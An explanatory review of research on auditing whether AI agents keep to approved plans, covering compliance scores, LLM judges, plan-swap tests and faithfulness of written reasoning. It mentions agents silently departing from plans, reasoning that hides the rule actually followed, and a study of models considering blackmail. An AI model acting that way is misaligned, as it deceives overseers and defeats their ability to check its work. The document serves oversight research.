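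The plan also led to some failures. Each model solved between 11 and 34 problems without a plan that it had not solved with one. Many of these differences were due to chance, because agents often get different results on the same task. When the researchers counted only tasks on which a model had consistently succeeded or consistently failed under the standard plan, between 4 and 16 remained for each model. In these cases, the plan told the agent to reproduce the bug, but the agent wrote a faulty test and then kept revising its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug correctly. The researchers warn that the model may have found the correct fix because it had seen the solution in training.

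### Incomplete plans, extra steps and reminders

Removing a single phase from the plan often did more harm than removing the whole plan. Part of the reason is that agents seem to treat a missing phase as a sign to skip it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that lacked only the reproduction phase, and their success rates fell notably under the incomplete plan. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the validation phase, which it normally used to catch bad patches before submitting them. So the plan has some influence even on models with strong habits.

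The pattern wasn't uniform. DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse when the plan left it out. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell sharply, but this had little to do with planning. After the researchers removed reproduction from the plan, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, printing commands as ordinary text, so the software couldn't execute them and eventually stopped. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the researchers only added a request to summarize the work at the end. Almost any edit to the instructions seems able to disrupt this model, so its results are weak evidence that an incomplete plan is worse than none.

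For the other three models, the request for a summary made almost no difference. Asking them to run the existing tests at the start and end had little effect on Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran them, but DeepSeek-V3 did worse. The tests produced long output early in its run, and it tended to work on the test environment instead of the bug. A reviewer who adds a sensible check to a plan can therefore lower an agent's performance if the agent isn't used to doing that check.

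Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. It clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models' compliance scores stayed about the same, so their improvement must have come from something the score doesn't measure. The researchers observed that reminders kept agents from wandering into unrelated parts of the code, which could help without changing the phases that appear in the log. Even with reminders, compliance averaged only 0.42 in DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, compared with 0.71 in its successful runs.

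### Which causes the study tested

Liu and colleagues propose several reasons why agents depart from the plan, some better supported than others. To test whether models have their own routines, they took the plan away, and the routines appeared. But they didn't train any models, so they can't say which kind of training produced the routines.

They also suspected that an agent loses track of the plan as its context fills up with error messages and file contents, and they used the reminders to test this. DeepSeek-V3 complied more when reminded, which supports the idea. Compliance did not change for the other models, which suggests that their departures had other causes.

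Another possible cause is that the models had seen SWE-bench Verified problems, or successful attempts at them, during training. An agent might then appear to follow the plan when it was repeating a familiar sequence, or might skip a phase because it had memorized the answer. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, where compliance was 13% lower on average. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly repeated navigation and patching, and often never reached validation.

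SWE-bench Pro is both less familiar to the models and harder, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also covers only 31 tasks. The models failed on most of the 266 available, so the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. Since successful runs tend to follow the plan more closely, this selection may have made the drop in compliance look smaller than it would be across the whole benchmark.

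The researchers speculate that DeepSeek-R1's malformed tool calls result from training that favoured short-term reward. They didn't vary the reward or compare the model before and after training, so the study provides no direct evidence that training on results weakens how closely agents follow plans.

Chance affects the compliance scores less than the success rates. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-R1 got the same result every time on only 287 of the 500 tasks, and GPT-5 mini, the most consistent model, on only 401. On the tasks where a model's result stayed the same, compliance was nearly the same as on the full set.

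### Using a language model as the judge

Fixed rules suit software repair because the plan always has the same four phases. They would be much harder to write for the health official's subquestions, since a program would have to recognize a search for admissions data from a comparable city. One alternative is to have a language model read the log and score how closely the agent kept to the plan.

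The Goal-Plan-Action framework of Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, takes this approach. Its seven criteria are whether the agent followed its plan, whether the result met the user's goal, how good the plan was, whether the agent chose suitable tools, whether it used them correctly, whether each step followed logically from what came before, and whether the agent wasted effort. The researchers give each criterion its own judge, a language model instructed to look for only that kind of problem. In most of their experiments, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.

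The adherence judge must first copy out the plan. It looks for a section labelled as a plan, then for a to-do list or planning notes. If it finds none of these, it must report that there is no plan. It may not reconstruct one from the agent's actions, because that plan would automatically match them. The judge then lists each departure and gives a score from 0 to 3. A 3 means that the agent completed every step, and that any departure was explicitly justified and caused by something external that the agent could not have foreseen. A 0 means that the agent skipped, reordered or replaced several steps without a real attempt to explain why. Scores of 1 and 2 are for minor departures with plausible explanations.

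Leaving out a required step counts against the agent even if the final answer is good. In one example from the judge's instructions, the plan was to find a climate report with a search tool, but the agent tried to open a file whose name it had made up. In another, the agent had planned to check every page of a list of papers but answered before finishing.

Jia and colleagues compared the judge's adherence scores with those of human annotators on 59 logs from an agent that answers research questions on the web. After they merged the two middle scores, the judge matched the annotators on 86.4% of the logs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The judge and annotators agreed less often on plan quality, with 69.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.50. The adherence judge was also fairly consistent when it scored the same logs five times,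 with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is again perfect agreement.

Experts had marked 281 errors in the test logs, 65 of which involved adherence, and the judge caught 58 of those 65. But only about half of the adherence errors it reported matched ones the experts had marked. Some of the rest were real errors that the experts had missed, so the true rate of false alarms is lower than this suggests, though the researchers don't give a figure. A judge like this is more useful for helping a person find where to look in a log than for deciding automatically that an agent broke its plan.

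All the evidence about the adherence judge comes from one research agent. The researchers also tried the framework on a coding agent and on Snowflake's own data agent, but they didn't evaluate adherence for either because neither agent's log contained an explicit plan. Auditors can use this method to check an approved plan only if the plan is in the log.

The framework's leniency towards revised plans matters a good deal in these logs, because the research agent's search component writes a new plan after at most four tool calls. The plan-quality judge offers some protection by checking what prompted the new plan and whether the change was justified. But neither judge compares the finished work with the original plan. To make that comparison, someone would have to give the judge the approved plan and have it score the whole log against that plan.

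In their follow-up on software agents, Liu and colleagues argue for judging logs with rules instead of a language model. A model can miss real problems and report imaginary ones, and it may give different answers about the same log. They think the risk is greater when the same model also has to advise the agent, because being asked for advice encourages it to find something wrong. In one example, an agent had just opened the exact location of the bug when the model reviewing its log concluded that the agent had not found the bug yet and told it to keep exploring. The agent spent its next five steps doing so.

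Rules have the opposite weakness, since they catch only what someone thought to write down. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses both. It adds a strict rule to the framework's measures, under which a run passes only if every step that can be checked occurs in the declared order.

### What a log cannot show

Comparing a log with a plan shows more reliably whether an agent did a step than whether it did the step properly. In the software study, a phase counts once it appears in the log. Agents that wrote faulty reproduction tests got full credit for reproduction, even though those tests misled them. A language model can judge the quality of a step to some extent, but it would need to understand the bug to notice that a test was wrong.

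Some plan steps leave little in the log for a judge to check. If a plan asks the agent to weigh the evidence, the only record may be a paragraph in which the agent claims to have done so. A judge can confirm that the paragraph exists and makes sense, but that doesn't show it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent reached its conclusion. The loan-officer experiment showed that a model can write sensible reasons while following a rule it never mentions.

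The most important limitation is that the log of a single run can't show how much an agent relies on the plan. Two agents could each complete all four phases in order and score 1, even if only one of them needed the plan to do so. Without it, that agent would only navigate and patch, scoring 0.63 against the standard plan, while the other would still complete all four phases in order.

Running the agents without a plan would separate these two, but it wouldn't show whether either would follow a particular change to the plan. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small, which had followed the standard order so consistently, still reproduced the bug first. This lowers the score only slightly, so an agent could ignore the only change to the plan and still appear to follow it closely. An agent that keeps to the old order has three of the four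 phases in the right sequence, which gives it an order compliance of 0.75 and, if it does nothing outside the plan, an overall score of 0.91.

DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan specified. But it had also done so without a plan, so the log can't show whether it was following the instruction or would have done the same anyway.

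## Changing the plan to test whether behaviour depends on it

The most direct way to measure how much an agent relies on its plan is to give it a different plan that is just as good and count how many of its actions change to match. Runs with a flawed plan, a generic plan or no plan help interpret the result.

### Five versions of the instructions

For the study of the low-emission zone, an auditor could run the same agent with five versions of its instructions:

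| Version | What the agent receives | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | The official's four subquestions, with two named comparison cities | How closely the agent keeps to the plan |
| Alternative plan | The same subquestions, with two other cities that are just as suitable | Whether the agent's actions change with the plan |
| Subtly wrong plan | The same subquestions, but one of the cities opened its own zone during the study | Whether the agent follows the error, reports it or quietly works around it |
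| Generic plan | "What evidence is available?" and similar items | Whether having any plan at all makes a difference |
| No plan | Only the official's question | What the agent does by default |

The alternative has to differ from the approved plan in something that the log records, such as which cities' admissions the agent looks up. The auditor repeats each version several times to allow for chance, and compares every log with both plans, whichever one the agent had. The auditor then measures reliance as the rise in actions that match the alternative when the agent receives the alternative instead of the approved plan:

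reliance = (share matching the alternative, given the alternative) − (share matching the alternative, given the approved plan)

Suppose that, over many tasks of this kind, 80% of the agent's choices match the approved plan when the agent has it, and 74% still match when the auditor deletes it. The plan then accounts for only 6 of the 80 points, although the 80% alone would look like good adherence. A gap this small is also hard to tell from chance. With 100 independent choices per version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and the auditor would need roughly 380 per version for a 6-point gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

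It is tempting to conclude that the agent hardly relies on its plan. But two agents could both score 80% and 74% and respond very differently to the alternative, as in this invented example:

| Instructions | Agent 1: matches approved plan | Agent 1: matches alternative | Agent 2: matches approved plan | Agent 2: matches alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 80% | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| No plan | 74% | 12% | 74% | 12% |
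| Alternative plan | 72% | 14% | 9% | 78% |

Agent 1 mostly does the same thing whatever its instructions, so its reliance on the plan is only 14 − 8 = 6 points. Agent 2 has the same habits but drops them when the plan requires something else, so its reliance is 78 − 8 = 70 points. If an official edits the plan to name different cities or remove a step, Agent 2 will usually follow the change, while Agent 1 usually won't.

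### Swapping the plans of real agents

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) found that current models can behave like Agent 2. They used 160 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, in which the agent could usefully start by looking up either of two items, such as two orders. They ran each task with no plan and with each of two plans that differed only in which item to look up first. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put B first.

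Deleting the A-first plan changed the share of runs that chose A by 6 points, while swapping it for the B-first plan changed that share by 91 points. Deleting the B-first plan also changed the share that chose B by 91 points. A researcher who tested only deletion could have concluded that the model barely used its plans if they deleted the A-first plan, or that it depended on them almost completely if they deleted the B-first plan. Li and colleagues call the first mistake the "default trap".

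An agent's default can be fairly arbitrary. In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the customer's list of orders, which had item A at the top and item B at the bottom. Without a plan, Luna's rate of choosing A on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. The measured effect of deleting the A-first plan rose from 3.3 points to 100, although the plan and the model had not changed. Swapping the plans had an effect of 100 points whichever way the list was ordered.

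Success rates alone would not have revealed this effect. When Li and colleagues let the agents finish a set of tasks, Luna succeeded on 80.0% of the retail tasks with no plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. These differences could easily be chance, yet swapping the plans changed how often a given lookup came first by 93 percentage points. Lower success without the plan, as in Liu and colleagues' no-plan runs, shows that the plan was useful, but not whether the agent would follow a different one.

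The averages also don't show some individual failures. In a task about comparing hotels, Luna asked for prices in every run, even when the plan put ratings first. Some of the variation is noise, since two runs of the same retail plan had different outcomes about 5% of the time for Luna and 13% of the time for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. An auditor needs these rates to judge whether swapping the plan changes the outcome more than rerunning the same plan does.

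These results are probably close to a best case for reliance on the plan. Choosing which record to open first takes the agent no extra work, and the researchers measured only the first relevant lookup, while the plan was still in view. In the retail and airline tasks, one sentence stating the priority shifted choices by 87 to 100 points, so the experiment may show obedience to a short instruction more than use of a plan with many steps. The researchers also supplied the plans, so nobody had approved them as the way to do the job. People who approve plans often want the agent to do something slower than it would choose by default. An auditor could test whether the agent follows such plans by using an alternative that takes more steps but leads to an equally good result.

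Agents may rely less on general guidance than on specific instructions. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports experiments with 13 models in which researchers altered the past experience given to agents. The agents consistently depended on raw records of earlier attempts, but they often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other experience to use. An approved plan is usually condensed too, but it gives instructions for the current task rather than lessons from an earlier one.

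### Earlier tests on written reasoning

The method of altering text to see whether behaviour changes comes partly from chain-of-thought research. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model reason about multiple-choice questions, then cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer from what remained. If the answer stayed the same, the missing reasoning had probably not affected it. Later researchers have used this truncation test to track how much models rely on their reasoning during training.

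In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. One question asked what share of all people own at least four televisions, if 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

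Lanham and colleagues scored each test from 0 (the change never affected the answer) to 1 (it always did). On algebra problems, cutting the reasoning scored 0.44 and inserting mistakes scored 0.52. On easy science questions, the scores were only 0.02 and 0.07. The model answered 96% of those questions correctly with or without reasoning, so reasoning made little difference there. But tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more didn't always score higher. On a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one point, yet cutting it had the second-largest effect of the eight tasks (0.26).

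The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra text of any kind would help, and found that it didn't. In a test of agents, substituting a generic plan similarly shows whether a benefit comes from the plan's content or just from having a plan.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tried a similar control on agents doing simulated household chores. The agents used ReAct, a method that alternates written thoughts with actions, and were given worked examples. The researchers replaced the thoughts in the examples with stock phrases that contained nothing about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and the rates of two versions of GPT-3.5 changed by less than four percentage points. The researchers concluded that the content of the thoughts had little influence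 on performance, although the success rate of the fourth model, Claude Opus, fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. Because the researchers edited the examples and not a plan for the current task, the agents could still write useful thoughts of their own.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applied the error-insertion test to single steps in an agent's reasoning. An agent built on GPT-4o answered questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. Khanzadeh then reversed the logic of its first reasoning step and let it continue from there. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how similar the new answer was to the original. If the two were nearly the same, Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness:

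| Subject | Average similarity of the answers | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.94 | 92% |
| Science | 0.97 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 20% |

The evidence for these rates is thin. The set-up is described as having 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from only 30 audited traces, which gives a margin of error from about 59% to 88%. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from the same 30 traces, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% would require at least 40. Still, the agent's answer depended more on the written steps when it had to calculate something than when it could recall a fact, which matches the pattern Lanham and colleagues found.

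Both studies tested reasoning that the model wrote for itself, which nobody had approved. An approved plan usually reaches the agent as an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Agents might therefore depend on an approved plan more than these results suggest.

### Inserted errors on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly whether a task's difficulty changes how much a written step matters. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. They then counted how often the model carried the error through to a wrong answer:

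| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Exam questions on many subjects | Hard reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The researchers changed numbers and operations in the grade-school problems but inserted false claims or faulty logic in the other tasks, so they also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. With Gemma, false claims in grade-school problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. Errors also led to wrong answers more often when they came early in the reasoning (33.5%) than late (22.5%), partly because more steps depended on them.

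The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Two human annotators checked a random sample and found that Gemma had carried the error through in 24% of the hard reasoning problems, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% and zero on the easier sets, so the trend remained but was flatter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill carried fewer errors through than the other two models, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its own work. All three models are small, so the results may not apply to the much larger ones in current agents.

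The trend suggests that a wrong step in an approved plan is least likely to cause harm on tasks the agent could do without the plan, and most likely to do so on tasks near the limit of its ability. An audit on easy tasks could therefore find almost no reliance on the plan, even if the agent depends heavily on it for hard tasks.

But an agent may follow errors more often on hard problems because it depends more on the written steps there, or it may depend on them just as much on easy problems but spot the errors more easily. A test that only inserts errors can't separate these explanations. Jia and Mu used a model to label whether each answer had ignored the error or corrected it. Among answers that didn't carry the error through, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they instructed the labelling model.

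### When the executor corrects the plan

An executor that corrects a wrong plan will look as if it doesn't rely on plans at all. In one of Khanzadeh's tests, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming. The agent's final answer barely changed, which Khanzadeh counted as a violation. Khanzadeh also found that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to what they knew. Most users would want an agent to do this. The violation rates for general knowledge and science may therefore be high mainly because the model knew the facts.

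Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, partly address this problem by separating open corrections from silent ones. They inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into the output of 12 reasoning models, and used only cases in which that reasoning supported a different conclusion from the model's own. They counted the output as consistent if the model pointed out the flaw before changing course, and as inconsistent if it switched to another conclusion without pointing out the flaw. They classed 49.7% of cases as unfaithful, mostly because of inconsistency after the insertion.

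Even this scoring penalises a careful model. A case counts as faithful only if the inserted text also changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. A model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original answer is consistent, but it still fails the paper's definition because neither changed.

Distinguishing open from silent corrections is useful for approved plans, even if the overall score is not, because an agent that silently corrects a plan also departs from it without telling anyone. An auditor can give the agent the subtly wrong plan and count how often it reports the error, works around it without saying so, or follows it, but shouldn't treat any of these responses as a measure of how much the agent relies on the plan.

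In a test of reliance, the two plans should be equally good, so that the agent has no reason to correct either. The auditor can check this by comparing how often agents succeed with each plan. In the retail and airline tasks that Li and colleagues ran to completion, the two plans' success rates differed by no more than 7.7 percentage points for any model, and all the differences were compatible with chance. But with only 15 retail and 13 airline tasks, the comparison could have missed a real difference in quality.

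A further check is to test the swap in both directions. If an agent follows plan A when it is given A and plan B when it is given B, a preference for the better plan can't explain both results. If it follows only A, the auditor still has to work out whether A is better or just matches the agent's habits.

Another way around the objection is to give correct text to an agent that would otherwise fail. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with a simulated robot arm. Its controlling model reads an instruction, writes a short passage about what to do next, and then produces the movements. The researchers changed the names of objects in the instruction, the written reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box":

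| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot had the wrong instruction, restoring the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. The robot can't have been correcting the error from its own knowledge, because the reasoning was the only text that still named the original goal. Its movements therefore depended on the text, though not completely. Success remained 38 points below normal, a much larger shortfall than the 5 to 15 points the researchers had predicted. The experiment tested the model's own reasoning rather than a plan submitted for approval, but the same design would work for a plan.

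Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which the robot couldn't tell from the scene what to do. Wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points in an earlier measurement on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the kind of task revealed more about what to do. This is another reason to test an agent on choices that it can't settle without the plan.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) also repaired errors instead of inserting them. They replaced one step at a time in 1,299 failed agent runs to see whether the run would then succeed, and found a successful repair for 555 of them (42.7%). On three of the four sets of tasks, however, they had a model predict the outcome of the repaired run instead of carrying the run out. They also counted a step as the cause of the failure if any of three replacements worked, so some of the successes may be luck. On the fourth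 set, which consisted of coding tasks, they did run the repaired programs, and the repair rate was about the same, at 41.2%.

The wording of an alternative can matter as much as its quality. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in invented scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or soon overrode text that didn't fit what came before.

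It may be better to have the agent write several plans for the same task and swap one good plan for another, because a handwritten alternative could make the agent's reliance on the plan look lower than it is. The two plans still have to differ in a choice that the log records, which may be difficult if the agent keeps writing the same plan.

Macar and colleagues also found that deleting a sentence may not remove its content, since the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. Statements about what to do next were especially likely to return, but keeping them out altogether had a large effect. An agent that loses its plan could restore it in the same way, so a run meant to have no plan may still have one. The auditor should check the logs of these runs for a new plan that the agent wrote for itself.

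### Whether the plan still matters later in the task

Most of these tests measure how a text affects an answer or action that soon follows it. But an agent may take dozens of actions after someone approves its plan, and the plan could lose influence along the way. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for this loss inside the model with a method called replay pairing.

Their agents did household chores in ALFWorld. Before the second action, the researchers asked the agent to write a step-by-step plan, which then stayed in its history. After the run, they showed the model the same sequence of actions and observations again, but without the request for a plan and the reply. Just before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. If **h**₁ is the hidden state with the plan exchange and **h**₂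 the hidden state without it, the contrast is

contrast = 1 − cos(**h**₁, **h**₂)

The contrast is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 80 tasks was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. It dropped similarly for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.382 to 0.068. In Qwen3, a reasoning model, the contrast grew during the task and reached about 0.13 by the latest actions measured. That result comes from only 15 tasks, with longer runs, but it shows that the drop seen in the Llama models doesn't happen in every model.

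Mehta and Datta list several reasons why the contrast may not measure the influence of the plan's content. Including the plan makes the history longer, which shifts the position of all the text after it, and adds an exchange to the conversation. Either difference could change the hidden states regardless of what the plan said. Ruling this out would require controls such as filler text of the same length or a plan with its steps shuffled.

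The thoughts the agent wrote after making the plan can also repeat parts of it. The researchers replayed these thoughts in both versions, so the history meant to lack the plan still contained some of it. Reasoning models write more of this text. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from only the version without the plan, the two histories differed even before the plan appeared, so a fair comparison has to treat the reasoning the same way in both.

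The contrast can drop even if the model hasn't forgotten its plan. Once the agent has gone to the fridge because of the plan, both histories show it there, and the plan has already had its effect. Hidden states can also change without changing what the agent does. In 31 runs that strayed from the plan according to a judge model, the contrast usually fell below 0.05 before the first departure, by an average of 4.5 steps. But the contrast falls quickly in these models anyway, so the drop could easily come first without causing the departure. A more direct test would be to swap the plan halfway through the task and see whether the later actions change.

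Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent really does lose part of its history. Developers often delete old messages because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers ran each of these policies 150 times:

| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Its full history | 56.7% |
| The basic instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
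| The same, plus the plan exchange | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not help, and the second and third rows differ by only two runs. The researchers caution that the shortened histories also lacked earlier observations and actions, and that the policies left the agent with different amounts of text. They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't calculate margins of error. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from removing the plan, but it suggests that an agent needs more than its plan to finish the task. An agent that can still read the step "put the soap in the cabinet" but has lost the message about where it saw the soap has to start searching again.

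## Older networks with human-designed parts trained on final answers

Before language models could write plans, researchers divided tasks into steps and built neural networks with parts meant to perform them. They trained each network as a whole on final answers and later checked whether the parts performed their intended steps. These networks did not write out their reasoning, and nobody approved plans for individual tasks. But people had chosen the steps, so the experiments show how training on results can affect a human-designed decomposition.

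### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program in which each instruction is a small neural network, called a module. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example "All the dogs are black", which the network must judge true or false of some images. The program is

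equal( count( find[dogs] ), count( filter[black]( find[dogs] ) ) )

The find module should mark every dog, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal. The network's design guarantees that it follows the program, because it can't skip a module or change the order.

Researchers usually trained these networks only on whether the final answer was right. In the paper's example, a network trained this way answered correctly even though its find module had missed one of the dogs. The module was doing the filtering as well as the finding.

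To measure how well the modules did their jobs, Subramanian and colleagues gave the network the correct program for each sentence. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have picked. The researchers then calculated an F1 score, which is high only if a module picks most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The modules could choose only among boxes from a separate object detector, so the best possible average score was 0.89. The researchers call this measure "module-wise faithfulness", but it shows whether each module did its assigned job, not whether stated reasoning reflects what produced an answer.

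| Network | Accuracy | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter trained on their own jobs first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter received the image features, so it could count correctly even when the find module's output was meaningless. The network with this counter was almost exactly as accurate as one with no modules, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. The simpler counters had to rely on the modules before them, which improved those modules.

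Limiting each module to its own words is an early form of isolating a subquestion. Without this limit, the network's representation of "car" in "a red car" also carries information about "red", so the find module can select only red cars, leaving nothing for the filter module to remove. With all the changes, the module score rose from 0.11 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Some of the remaining errors occurred because modules did their own tasks poorly. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data.

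In a second experiment, on questions about written passages, supervising the modules did not lower accuracy. When the researchers also trained some modules on their expected outputs, the error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5 and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Leaving out the modules for sorting and comparing raised the error to 8.4. Without a module to pick the longest touchdown, for example, the module for finding touchdowns had to find the longest one itself.

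Modules that worked more as intended only sometimes helped networks answer new kinds of question. When a network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, supervising its modules raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the image task, however, the network with the worst module score tended to generalize best.

Researchers still judge explanations of networks by their intermediate steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines an explanation's faithfulness by the values it gives for each layer of a network, so an explanation can get the final output right and still be unfaithful.

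### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have chosen, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. They compared three ways to train the stages:

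- Independent training teaches the second stage on the true concepts, as people labelled them.
- Sequential training finishes the first stage and then teaches the second on the first stage's predictions.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimizing the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ puts most of the weight on the answer.

| Training | Error in x-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
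|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Making the model base its answers on human-defined concepts reduced its accuracy on bird images but not on x-rays. Training the concepts and the final answer together recovered most of the lost accuracy, because the model could adjust its concepts to suit the answer.

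A user can test how much the second stage relies on a concept's intended meaning by correcting the concept and seeing whether the answer improves. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the x-ray model, replacing its concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. The independent model did better than the others when they corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse when they corrected none.

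This trade-off remains. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, so it uses sequential training as a compromise.

### How a concept score leaks the answer

Correcting a concept can make the answer worse because of leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the first stage can score fur slightly higher for cats and tail slightly higher for dogs, and the second stage can compare the two. With invented numbers:

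| Photo | Fur | Tail | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.95 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | Dog |
| The same dog, after a user sets fur to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | Cat |

The user has correctly confirmed that the dog has fur, and the model now calls it a cat.

Joint training strongly favours this code. Suppose the first stage would otherwise give both concepts a score of 0.96. With the usual logarithmic loss, changing the scores to 0.97 and 0.95 raises the concept loss by only about 0.0001. If cats and dogs are equally common, a second stage that can't tell them apart has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the code can reduce this almost to zero. So λ would have to exceed about 6,000 before using the code increased the total loss. Koh and colleagues used 1 for their main x-ray model and 0.01 for birds.

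When Havasi and colleagues trained a bird model jointly with λ at 0.01, it named the right species in 82.1% of photos but got every concept right in only 0.1%. Allowing only yes-or-no concepts raised the share of photos with every concept right to 68.0%, and species accuracy was 79.5%. When they also let the model use its earlier concept predictions, that share rose to 81.4% and species accuracy to 81.7%, and correcting concepts improved its species predictions.

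Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a jointly trained model with a single concept did far better than a predictor given that concept's true value, while separately trained models did about as well as the predictor. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found a leak with sequential training. A first stage was trained to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second stage then had to judge from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct answers for the two concepts were always "no", so they allowed only a 50% guess, but the model reached 69%. A score for "is a 4" partly reflects the digit's shape, which gives a clue to which digit it is, and the first stage passed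 on this clue even though nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

Leakage is worse when the concepts leave out something the answer needs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the model had scores for only two. After joint training, its answers were still almost perfect because the two scores also carried information about the third concept. The researchers added a spare score for the missing concept, but the model didn't consistently use it for that concept.

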